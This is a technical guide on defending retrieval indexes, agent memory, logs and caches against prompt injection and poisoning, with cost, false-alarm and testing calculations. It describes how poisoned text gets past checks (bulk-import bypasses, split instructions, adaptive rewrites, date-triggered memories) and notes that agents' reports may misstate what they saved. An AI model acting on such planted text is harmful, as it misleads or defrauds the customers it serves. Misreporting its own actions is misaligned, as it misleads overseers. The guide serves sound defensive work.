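If a write-side check and a read-side check cost the same, the break-even point is W/k = 2,000 questions a day. At 50,000 questions a day, the daily bills would match only if each write-side check cost 25 times as much as a read-side check. A team could therefore afford a large judge model before storage and only a small classifier at retrieval. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, likewise notes that filtering before text is embedded can be more complex and take longer.

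The amount of computation per check varies. In Bhowmik's tests, the read-side reranker made 3.4 times as many model calls as the write-side check but used only twice as many tokens, because it judged shorter texts. Other read-side methods need far more computation. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes one that traces an answer back to the retrieved words that influenced it. Going from 5 to 10 documents per question raised its time per question from 3.76 to 10.09 seconds and its false positive rate from 13.16% to 58.32%. At 10 seconds each, 50,000 questions a day would take about 140 hours of computing, or six machines running around the clock.

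Rescanning the index after detector updates adds write-side checks. A monthly rescan raises the average to about 53,000 checks a day, still roughly a ninth of the read-side total. The team would have to rescan about every two days for the write-side total to match it.

### Reusing a verdict when the text hasn't changed

With a verdict cache, a read-side check can reuse its decision on a chunk whose text hasn't changed. If a share h of retrievals hit the cache, the application runs 500,000 × (1 − h) checks a day. This equals the write-side check's 20,000 when h is 96%.

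The share could well be higher, because customers never retrieve some chunks. If they retrieve only 30% of them, the read-side check eventually runs on 300,000 of the old chunks and about 6,000 of each day's new ones. If the system reuses past results, the read-side check never runs on more texts than a write-side check would, and after a detector update it reruns only on the chunks that customers still retrieve.

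But a reusable verdict has to depend on the text alone, not on the question, the customer's account or the other nine chunks, so it loses most of the benefit of checking at retrieval. It amounts to a write-side check that runs late, while the first customer waits. It still covers text that was stored without a check.

A team can keep some of the context by splitting the check in two. The application stores the verdict from a full check of the text, then runs only a cheaper comparison with the question each time the text is read back. If that comparison costs a hundredth of a full check, 500,000 comparisons cost as much as 5,000 full checks.

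### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that 50 of the million chunks are poisoned. The write-side check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The initial scan then raises 45 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The precision, or share of true alarms, is

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

where π is the share of poisoned chunks, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Here it is 0.9%. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours, or four working weeks. After that, each day's new chunks produce about 100 false alarms and, if attackers keep up the same rate, roughly one true one.

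For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate F would have to fall to about 0.0045%, or 45 false alarms per million chunks. That is less than a hundredth of the assumed rate.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) did this calculation for a detector that looked almost perfect on ordinary test data. Its precision was 89.3% when one text in ten was an attack and 7.0% when one in a thousand was. At 50 attacks in a million texts, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.4%. *PromptShield* (January 2025) judged a detector that wrongly blocked 3% of harmless use unfit for practical applications. On this index, a 3% rate would produce 30,000 false alarms in the first scan.

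Published false positive rates can also make a detector look better than it is. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a false positive rate of 1%, but it sets the threshold using the same harmless texts it tests on, and notes that this favours the detectors. A company can't do this, because it has to choose its threshold before it sees the traffic.

The assumed 50 in a million is hard to compare with real attack rates. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in a million. Their search couldn't find unfamiliar wording or plain false statements, so it undercounts injections. But site owners planted most of the injections themselves, often to interfere with AI systems that collect their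 pages, and not all are attacks on the reader. A company with a determined enemy and an open web form could have a much higher rate.

The study also shows that a crude filter can raise few false alarms. The phrases matched 20,350 pages, and nearly half contained real injections, so the filter flagged only about 9 harmless pages in a million. A similar filter could quarantine text automatically on an ordinary index. It would miss most of the subtler attacks, though, so a team would still want a classifier, whose alarms would trigger a milder response than quarantine.

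The company could send the classifier's alarms to a stronger judge. If the judge confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 40 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Precision rises to 29% and the judge reads only about 5,000 chunks, but the company misses four or five more attacks than with the classifier alone.

A team can also check fewer texts. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against impersonation and fraud, suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. If outsiders wrote 100,000 of the chunks, including all 50 poisoned ones, scanning only those 100,000 would leave about 500 false alarms and raise precision to 8%. This depends on correct labels for where each chunk came from.

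### Why retrieved text may contain more poison

Attackers write text to be retrieved, so it can make up a much larger share of the retrieved chunks than of the store. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents for each question in a collection of scientific papers. The five made up 0.10% of the collection, but keyword search ranked all of them in the top ten for their question. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact question. When the five documents included only two randomly chosen words from a long question, hybrid search ranked at least one of them in the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, this rose to 89.5%.

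Sung and colleagues caution that these tests measure concentrated targeting and don't estimate how often attacks happen. The poisoned share of all retrieved text depends on how often customers ask the targeted questions. Suppose the 50 poisoned chunks target ten questions, five chunks each, and customers ask those questions 50 times a day in total. Then 250 of the 500,000 chunks retrieved each day are poisoned, or 0.05%, which is ten times the share in the store. The same detector would raise 225 true alarms and about 2,500 false ones a day, for a precision of 8%. If customers asked those questions only five times a day, the share would be the same as in the store, and if nobody asked them it would be zero.

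Ordinary processing can also keep poisoned text out of the results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that many attacks optimise a whole document, while real systems retrieve chunks and often reorder them with a second model. A document written to rank highly may rank much lower once it is split.

Read-side alarms repeat, so reviewers should see each chunk once, with a count of how often questions retrieved it.

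### A wrong block and a wrong drop

When a write-side check wrongly blocks a chunk, every customer and every application loses it until someone releases it. People may not notice, because search results don't show that a chunk is missing. A read-side check that wrongly drops a chunk affects one answer at a time and leaves the text in the store, so a better detector can let it through at the next question.

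The total loss can still be similar. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a question that retrieves ten harmless chunks has a 4.9% chance of losing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. This would affect about 2,400 questions a day. A write-side check with the same detector would remove the same chunks, and the search would fill their places with the next best ones. A read-side check can replace them only if the application retrieves extra candidates.

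Most blocked chunks would never have been retrieved, so blocking them doesn't affect any answers. But if 40 questions a day depend on an outage notice that spends three days in quarantine, 120 answers will lack it. The application can keep a separate search index of quarantined text that the model can't access, and count how often each chunk would have ranked in the top ten results. Reviewers can then start with the chunks that have the highest counts.

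### Attacks that get past both checks

Suppose 10% of poisoned writes bypass the write-side check, perhaps through a bulk import, and the check misses 30% of the poisoned text it inspects. The read-side check misses 40%, and each check always gives the same verdict on the same text. With b for the bypass rate and m_w and m_r for the miss rates, the share of attacks that gets through is

- **Write-side check only:** b + (1 − b) × m_w = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%
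- **Read-side check only:** m_r = 40%
- **Both checks:** b × m_r + (1 − b) × m_w × m_r|w

The last term, m_r|w, is the share of the write-side check's misses that the read-side check also misses. If the two checks miss attacks independently, m_r|w equals m_r and together they let through 0.37 × 0.40 = 14.8%. If the read-side check misses every attack the write-side check missed, m_r|w is 1 and the total is 0.04 + 0.27 = 31%.

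In that worst case, the second check helps only by catching some of the text that bypassed the first. The team would do slightly better to close the bypass and install no second check, which would leave 30% of attacks undetected. Two copies of one detector may add little because, given the same text and threshold, the second misses whatever the first missed. The second copy becomes useful if it is a newer version or also receives the question.

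Most pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two checks that inspect the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When ρ is zero, the combined miss rate is p₁ × p₂. A positive correlation reduces the benefit of the second check, but the check still helps if it stops any attack the first one misses.

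*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the misses of different checks on agents' proposed actions overlap. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. One of those judges combined with 174 fixed rules missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Using judges from different companies helped little.

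The table below applies Yang's median correlations to the example, using those from the stricter of two scoring rules. The correlations come from checks on actions, so they only indicate how much the choice of detector could matter here.

| Pair of checks | ρ | Missed by both, of text both inspect | Total that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Fixed rules and a model judge | 0.014 | 12.3% | 15.1% |
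| Two model judges | 0.43 | 21.7% | 23.5% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 0.80 | 30.0% | 31.0% |

Yang's results favour combining different kinds of detector, but each kind has to work well. The fixed rules weren't written for cloud systems, and they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about them. Adding rules for those systems lowered the miss rate of the rules on their own but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. The tests also didn't include attacks adapted to the checks, and an attacker could look for text that passes both the rules and the judges.

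The formula can't replace testing the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful answers. Wherever they had enough data to tell, their combined defences let through more attacks than expected from measuring each defence separately. The combination also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. In the illustrative index, if two checks each flagged 0.5% of harmless text independently, together they would flag about 1%, so adding the second check to reduce misses would roughly double the false alarms.

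### Delay, privacy and other readers

A write-side check delays when new text becomes available, which matters little for a manual but more for an outage notice. A read-side check delays the answer. If ten checks run in parallel and each has a 1% chance of being slow, the answer has a 9.6% chance of being slow. FINOS warns that filtering a model's output disrupts streaming, in which the customer reads the answer as the model writes it. A read-side check avoids this because it finishes before the model starts, but it delays the first word.

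Privacy matters most when another company runs the detector. A write-side check sends that company every document, including those nobody will ever retrieve. A read-side check sends only retrieved text, but may send it repeatedly, and if it also sends the question, that company learns what each customer is asking about. Running the detector in-house avoids both kinds of disclosure. FINOS also advises removing private information before sending text to an outside embedding service, and a read-side check runs too late to do this.

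A write-side check protects every application that later reads the store, including those that other teams add later, while a read-side check protects only the applications that run it. If an unprotected application accounts for 20% of the reads of poisoned text, the read-side check's overall miss rate in the example rises from 40% to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52%, while the write-side rate stays at 37%. But if more than about 14% of poisoned writes bypass the write-side check, a read-side check that covers every application misses fewer attacks.

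### Which check to install first

For some stores, the number of reads and writes largely determines which placement is better. A company might log 10 million entries a day while its models read only 50,000 of them, so checking every entry before storing it would take 200 times as many checks as checking only the entries a model reads. A response cache might save 100,000 answers a day and reuse only 8,000 of them. Checking each answer when a question first matches it would take 8,000 checks instead of 100,000, but the customers who trigger those checks would have to wait for them to finish.

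Logs also need especially careful handling of false alarms. One of Shire and Kim's detectors flagged 31% of the harmless prompts about security they took from public collections. Raising the threshold would do little, because about a third of all the harmless security-related test prompts scored above 0.9 out of 1. Extra training on harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. Results may differ on real log entries, but a detector that reacts to security vocabulary is a poor way to decide which entries to delete.

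For agent memory, the strongest reason to start with write-side checks is that the application still has the conversation or document that each proposed record came from. In tests by Gao and colleagues, write-side checks also reduced harm more overall than read-side ranking, although the two differed in method as well as placement.

| Store | First check | Second check | Reason | What would change the choice |
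|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-document index | Write-side scan of the extracted text, with quarantine | Read-side comparison of the retrieved chunks with the question and each other | One scan protects every reader and delays no answers; the second check can find groups of chunks aimed at one question | Put the read-side check first if the text comes from a live web search, many writes bypass the scan, or there are few questions per new chunk |
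| Personal agent memory | Write-side check of each proposed record against its source and the user's own messages | Action-side check on calls that send data or money | The source is still available when the agent proposes the record, and limits on actions can contain a false fact that looks plausible | Make the second check read-side if the agent only answers questions and has no tools with outside effects |
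| Security logs | Read-side check while preparing the model's copy, with the raw log unchanged | Action-side check on repair commands | Investigators need the evidence, and models read only a small share of the entries | Prepare and check the copy on arrival if a model reads every entry |
| Shared response cache | Write-side check of the complete answer before other users can receive it | Read-side comparison of the cached answer with the new question | The first user needn't wait, and a false alarm costs only another model call | Check at the first match if the application reuses few answers; give each customer company its own cache if answers contain private data |

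## Testing the checks and cleaning up after a miss

Even a well-placed check fails if an import job skips it or a tool reads the store without it. A team can find these gaps by planting harmless test items and tracing them from the store to the agent's actions.

### Planting test items and following them

The team needs a copy of the application with invented customers, and with tools that record each call instead of carrying it out. Each test item is a planted instruction to do something harmless and easy to spot, such as sending a file to an address on a domain the company owns. Every item uses a different address, so the team can trace any address that turns up in a summary or a tool call back to its item. A model may drop or rewrite the address when it saves a memory, so the team should also search for text with the same meaning as the item. Dash and colleagues use a format that is convenient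 to copy. They pair each planted text with the memory it should create and a later question that should bring that memory back.

The team plants test items through every write path, including web forms, uploads, email, tool results, bulk imports, restored backups, log fields, saved skills and caches. It records whether each item was stored, whether it reached a prompt and whether the agent acted on it. The evidence should come from the store, the prompt logs and the recorded tool calls, because an agent's reply may be wrong about what it did, for example by listing a note as ignored when the agent saved it.

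*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) followed 310 cases in this way on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. A model judged most of the stages and agreed with human annotators on about 91% of a sample, so these rates contain some error.

The later request must contain no attack text. *MemoryDojo* (2026) plants text in tool results during one session and does not change the user's requests or any later tool results, so the planted text can affect later sessions only through memory.

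The team runs the whole test set with no checks, with the write-side check alone, with the read-side check alone and with both. When both checks are on, few items get past the write-side check, so the team needs the read-side-only run to learn much about what the read-side check can catch. Each run should start from the same saved copy of the store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reset its agents' memories before every attack to a clean record of a five-day working week, which is more realistic than an empty store.

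The items should include plain instructions, false statements, instructions split between texts stored on different days, and texts that matter only when a certain task comes up. Ordinary traffic should run between the planting and the later request, because it competes with the planted text and causes the agent to summarise its history. Lin and colleagues report that adding harmless interactions in one of *MemoryDojo*'s tests changed how often the poison reached later tasks. The traffic should also include true updates from outsiders, to measure what the checks wrongly remove.

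After the first round, a tester who knows how the checks work rewrites the items that failed and tries again, making the same number of attempts against each version. The adaptive attack that defeated CleanBase shows how much this round can change the result.

If none of the n independent attacks in a test succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 10% for 30 attacks and 1% for 300. Rewordings of the same attack aren't independent, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten separate attacks.

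### Finding the fault in a table of results

The following results are invented. Each row covers 100 test items, and each cell gives how many reached the store, how many reached the model and how many the agent acted on. In the last row, the agent should act on the items, so higher numbers are better.

| Test items | No checks | Write-side only | Read-side only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a ticket | 100 / 80 / 50 | 10 / 8 / 5 | 100 / 12 / 7 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
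| Instruction in a bulk import | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 12 / 7 | 100 / 12 / 7 |
| Instruction in an upload, saved as a memory | 70 / 60 / 45 | 9 / 8 / 6 | 70 / 60 / 45 | 9 / 8 / 6 |
| Instruction split between two tickets | 100 / 60 / 40 | 94 / 56 / 37 | 100 / 15 / 10 | 94 / 14 / 9 |
| False address without an instruction | 100 / 80 / 40 | 96 / 77 / 38 | 100 / 76 / 38 | 96 / 73 / 36 |
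| True change of address | 100 / 80 / 76 | 97 / 78 / 74 | 100 / 71 / 67 | 97 / 69 / 65 |

The write-side check stops 90 of the 100 instructions in tickets but none of those in the bulk import. The detector evidently recognises the wording, so the import job probably bypasses it. The read-side check makes no difference in the memory row, which suggests that the code that loads memories never calls it. The team can confirm both faults if each check logs "passed", "flagged" or "did not run" for every item, because without "did not run" a bypass would look the same as a miss.

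Most split instructions pass the write-side check and fail the read-side check, which receives both pieces together. False addresses pass both checks, so moving the checks won't help. The team needs a list of approved addresses or a limit on what the agent can send. The last row shows that the read-side check also prevents 9 in every 76 correct uses of a true update.

In the ticket row, the two checks also appear to miss some of the same attacks. The read-side check alone let through 12 of 80 items, or 15%, but it let through 3 of the 8 that had passed the write-side check. Eight items are too few to be sure, so the team should plant more of the kind that passes the write-side check.

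### Why the test has to run for weeks

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes research by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Backdoor triggers and slow drift in particular could evade step-by-step evaluations until their effects appeared in later interactions.

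In a fuller version of the article on the South African site Stuff, the researcher adds that some agents' behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack developed. A team that stops testing once the agent behaves normally again could therefore miss the attack. The article supports testing over time, but it gives no success or detection rates for the four types, so it doesn't show how long a test should last.

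Other studies give examples of this delay. In *Trojan Hippo* (2026), Das, Piet and colleagues plant a memory through a single untrusted tool result, such as an email. The memory becomes active only when the user later discusses a sensitive subject such as money. Chen and colleagues describe a memory that becomes harmful because it goes out of date. A supplier's document contains a payment procedure valid until 30 June, and the agent saves the procedure without the date. A test on 1 June would find nothing wrong, but on 13 July the agent would send a payment to an obsolete account. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) likewise argues that a single snapshot can't establish whether an agent's memory is safe.

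The length of the test matters most for attacks tied to a date. A one-week test that starts on a random day has only about a 23% chance of including the end of a month. Testers can save time by moving the test system's clock forward and repeating the later request immediately after the write, after the next summary, after a week and after the next month-end. Each request should use its own copy of the store, because the agent may save new memories as it answers and so change the next result.

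### When an old verdict no longer holds

If a text passed a check in January, that result may be wrong by June. The owner of a web page may have changed it, the team may have a better detector, or a new agent with more powerful tools may have started reading the store.

To handle all three changes, the application saves three things with each verdict: a hash of the text and its origin label, the detector's version, and the set of tools open to the reader for whom it ran the check. It reuses the verdict only if

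- the hash is the same,
- the detector's version, including its prompt and threshold, is the same, and
- tools(reader now) ⊆ tools(reader at the time of the check).

The symbol ⊆ means that the current reader has no tool that the earlier one lacked. If the application checked a ticket for an agent that can search and answer, it needs to check the ticket again for an agent that can also send email. That second verdict still holds if the company later takes the email tool away.

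Rescanning text for a more powerful reader helps only if the check takes that reader into account. A detector that receives only the text will give the same result as before, so the application should use a lower alarm threshold for the new reader or give a judge model a list of that reader's tools. The same applies when a private memory becomes shared. Lin and colleagues describe a system in which copying a learned skill into another team's space requires a new decision there, because the evidence that justified learning the skill doesn't show that the new users are allowed to run it.

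The stored copy's hash also can't detect changes to the original page. The application should fetch the original again on a schedule, compare hashes and treat any difference as a new write. If an agent opens a link in a stored text, the linked page needs its own check at that moment.

When verdicts expire, the application can hold each text back until a fresh check at its next retrieval, instead of rescanning the whole store immediately. Meanwhile, it can rescan the rest in the background, starting with text that outsiders wrote and powerful agents read. It should rescan quarantined text too, because a better detector may clear some false alarms.

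### Why deleting the poisoned page can change nothing

Suppose the company's index includes a public web page that gives the attacker's address as the new diagnostics address. A nightly job has summarised the page, and the support system has used that summary to answer a customer and cached the answer. An engineer then finds the page and deletes it.

| What the engineer deletes | What remains | What the next customer gets |
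|---|---|---|
| The page | Summary and cached answer | The attacker's address, from the cache |
| The page and the cached answer | Summary | The attacker's address, from the summary, in an answer that the application caches again |
| The page and the summary | Cached answer | The attacker's address, until the entry expires |
| All three | Nothing, until the crawler runs again | A correct answer until the crawler saves the page again |

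The engineer therefore has to remove all three and block the source. Cleanup is harder when agents learn from their own work. In a study reported by Lin and colleagues, agents repeatedly derived new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance, and performance still didn't fully recover when every skill derived from them was removed too, though it improved more.

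Before deleting anything, the team should stop every model from reading the suspect texts, disable the matching cache entries and pause the jobs that write summaries. If nobody yet knows which text caused the harm, the team may have to block all text stored from one source since a certain date.

Next, the team preserves the evidence by suspending automatic log deletion and copying the store, the prompts, the identifiers of the retrieved texts and the tool calls to a place that no model can read. Without these records, the other customers who received the false address can't be identified from a cleaned store. Those customers need a warning because deleting the memory doesn't retract emails that were already sent.

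### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If the application logged the texts used for each answer, the team has a short list to check. Otherwise the team can run the question again, although the index may have changed since then. Either way, it has to work out which of the texts caused the answer.

RAGForensics, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts with a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

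1. The retriever fetches the K texts closest to the question.
2. A language model reads each text separately, with the question and the wrong answer, and judges whether that text contributed to the answer. Its prompt tells it to ignore its own background knowledge.
3. The system sets aside the texts the model flags and searches again without them.
4. It stops when it has found K texts that the model considers harmless.

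With K = 5, the first search might return three poisoned texts and two harmless ones. The second returns the same two harmless texts and three new ones, one of them poisoned. The third adds a fifth harmless text, and the search ends. This takes 15 model calls if the system judges every text again in each round, or 9 if it keeps its earlier verdicts. Both are far fewer than scanning a million chunks would take.

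The paper reports that the method traced accurately against three attacks on three datasets, and still worked against two attacks designed to evade it. But a user has to notice the wrong answer first, and the method finds only texts that the reported question retrieves, so the team should search the rest of the store for the attacker's address and for other texts from the same source. The model could also flag a legitimate manual that is out of date, because it leads to the same wrong answer. In one test, tracing by word-level influence wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless documents, so a person should confirm the result before deleting anything.

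A team can confirm which stored text caused the bad action by leaving out one text at a time and rerunning the request. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an airline-booking example in which a suspicious-looking memory was harmless and a normal-looking one supplied the attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the normal-looking memory changed the agent's action. The procedure needs one replay for each retrieved memory, and more if the model's answers vary from run to run. It can fail when two texts contain the same false address, because removing either one leaves the other. The team should then remove all the suspect texts together and restore them one at a time.

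### Removing or rebuilding what came from it

Once the team knows the source, it has to find every chunk, summary, memory and cached answer that came from it. This is easy if the application saved, with each derived text, the identifiers of all the texts the model was reading at the time. The team can then follow these links forward from the source until it finds nothing new. Without the saved identifiers, it has to search for different wordings of the false claim, and probably rebuild every summary that a job wrote after reading the source.

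Such links can flag a lot of harmless text for removal. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a memory system that counts everything visible to the writing model as a source. When a source is deleted, the system makes all memories directly or indirectly derived from it unreadable. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it summarised four turns at a time, the deletion erased 3.8%, close to the 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴) expected if the deleted turns were random. Before the system rebuilt anything, the whole-session version's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100, while the four-turn version's fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Summarising fewer turns at a time therefore greatly reduces the memory lost in a later clean-up, and it scored slightly better even before the deletion.

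Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is less reliable. Chen and colleagues gave agents with poisoned memories a general request to repair them, then inspected the store instead of relying on the agents' reports. In 56.1% of cases, the malicious content was gone and every required harmless memory remained. In some of the other cases, the agent may have removed the malicious content but also lost something useful. Results differed by up to 41.3 percentage points between the agent's built-in memory and other memory systems.

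The alternative is rollback, which restores the whole store from a copy made before the attack. If a poisoned page entered the company's index on 3 March and the team finds it on 20 March, restoring the copy from 2 March discards 17 days of writes. At 20,000 new chunks a day, that is 340,000 chunks to check and add again, so removing the affected texts individually makes more sense for a large index. For one user's memory of a few hundred records, rollback may be simpler and safer. The old copy may also contain data that a user has since asked the company to delete, so Lin and colleagues require a restored store to reflect all later deletions and changes in access.

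Lin and colleagues' rollback method, ChronoMem, restores whole memory snapshots and tests whether the agent behaves as if the later updates had never happened, but it doesn't generally deal with effects outside the memory. Another rollback method traces which memories led to which actions, keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes only the affected steps. It improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some faults came back later.

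Before reopening the store to models, the team replays the original question and several rewordings, once with the caches off and once with them on. It also searches the stores directly, because a text missing from search results may still be readable by another tool. It then asks harmless questions whose answers depend on the rebuilt summaries, and runs the whole replay again after the next crawl and the next nightly summary. The team also adds the attack to its permanent test set, with the real address replaced by a harmless one.
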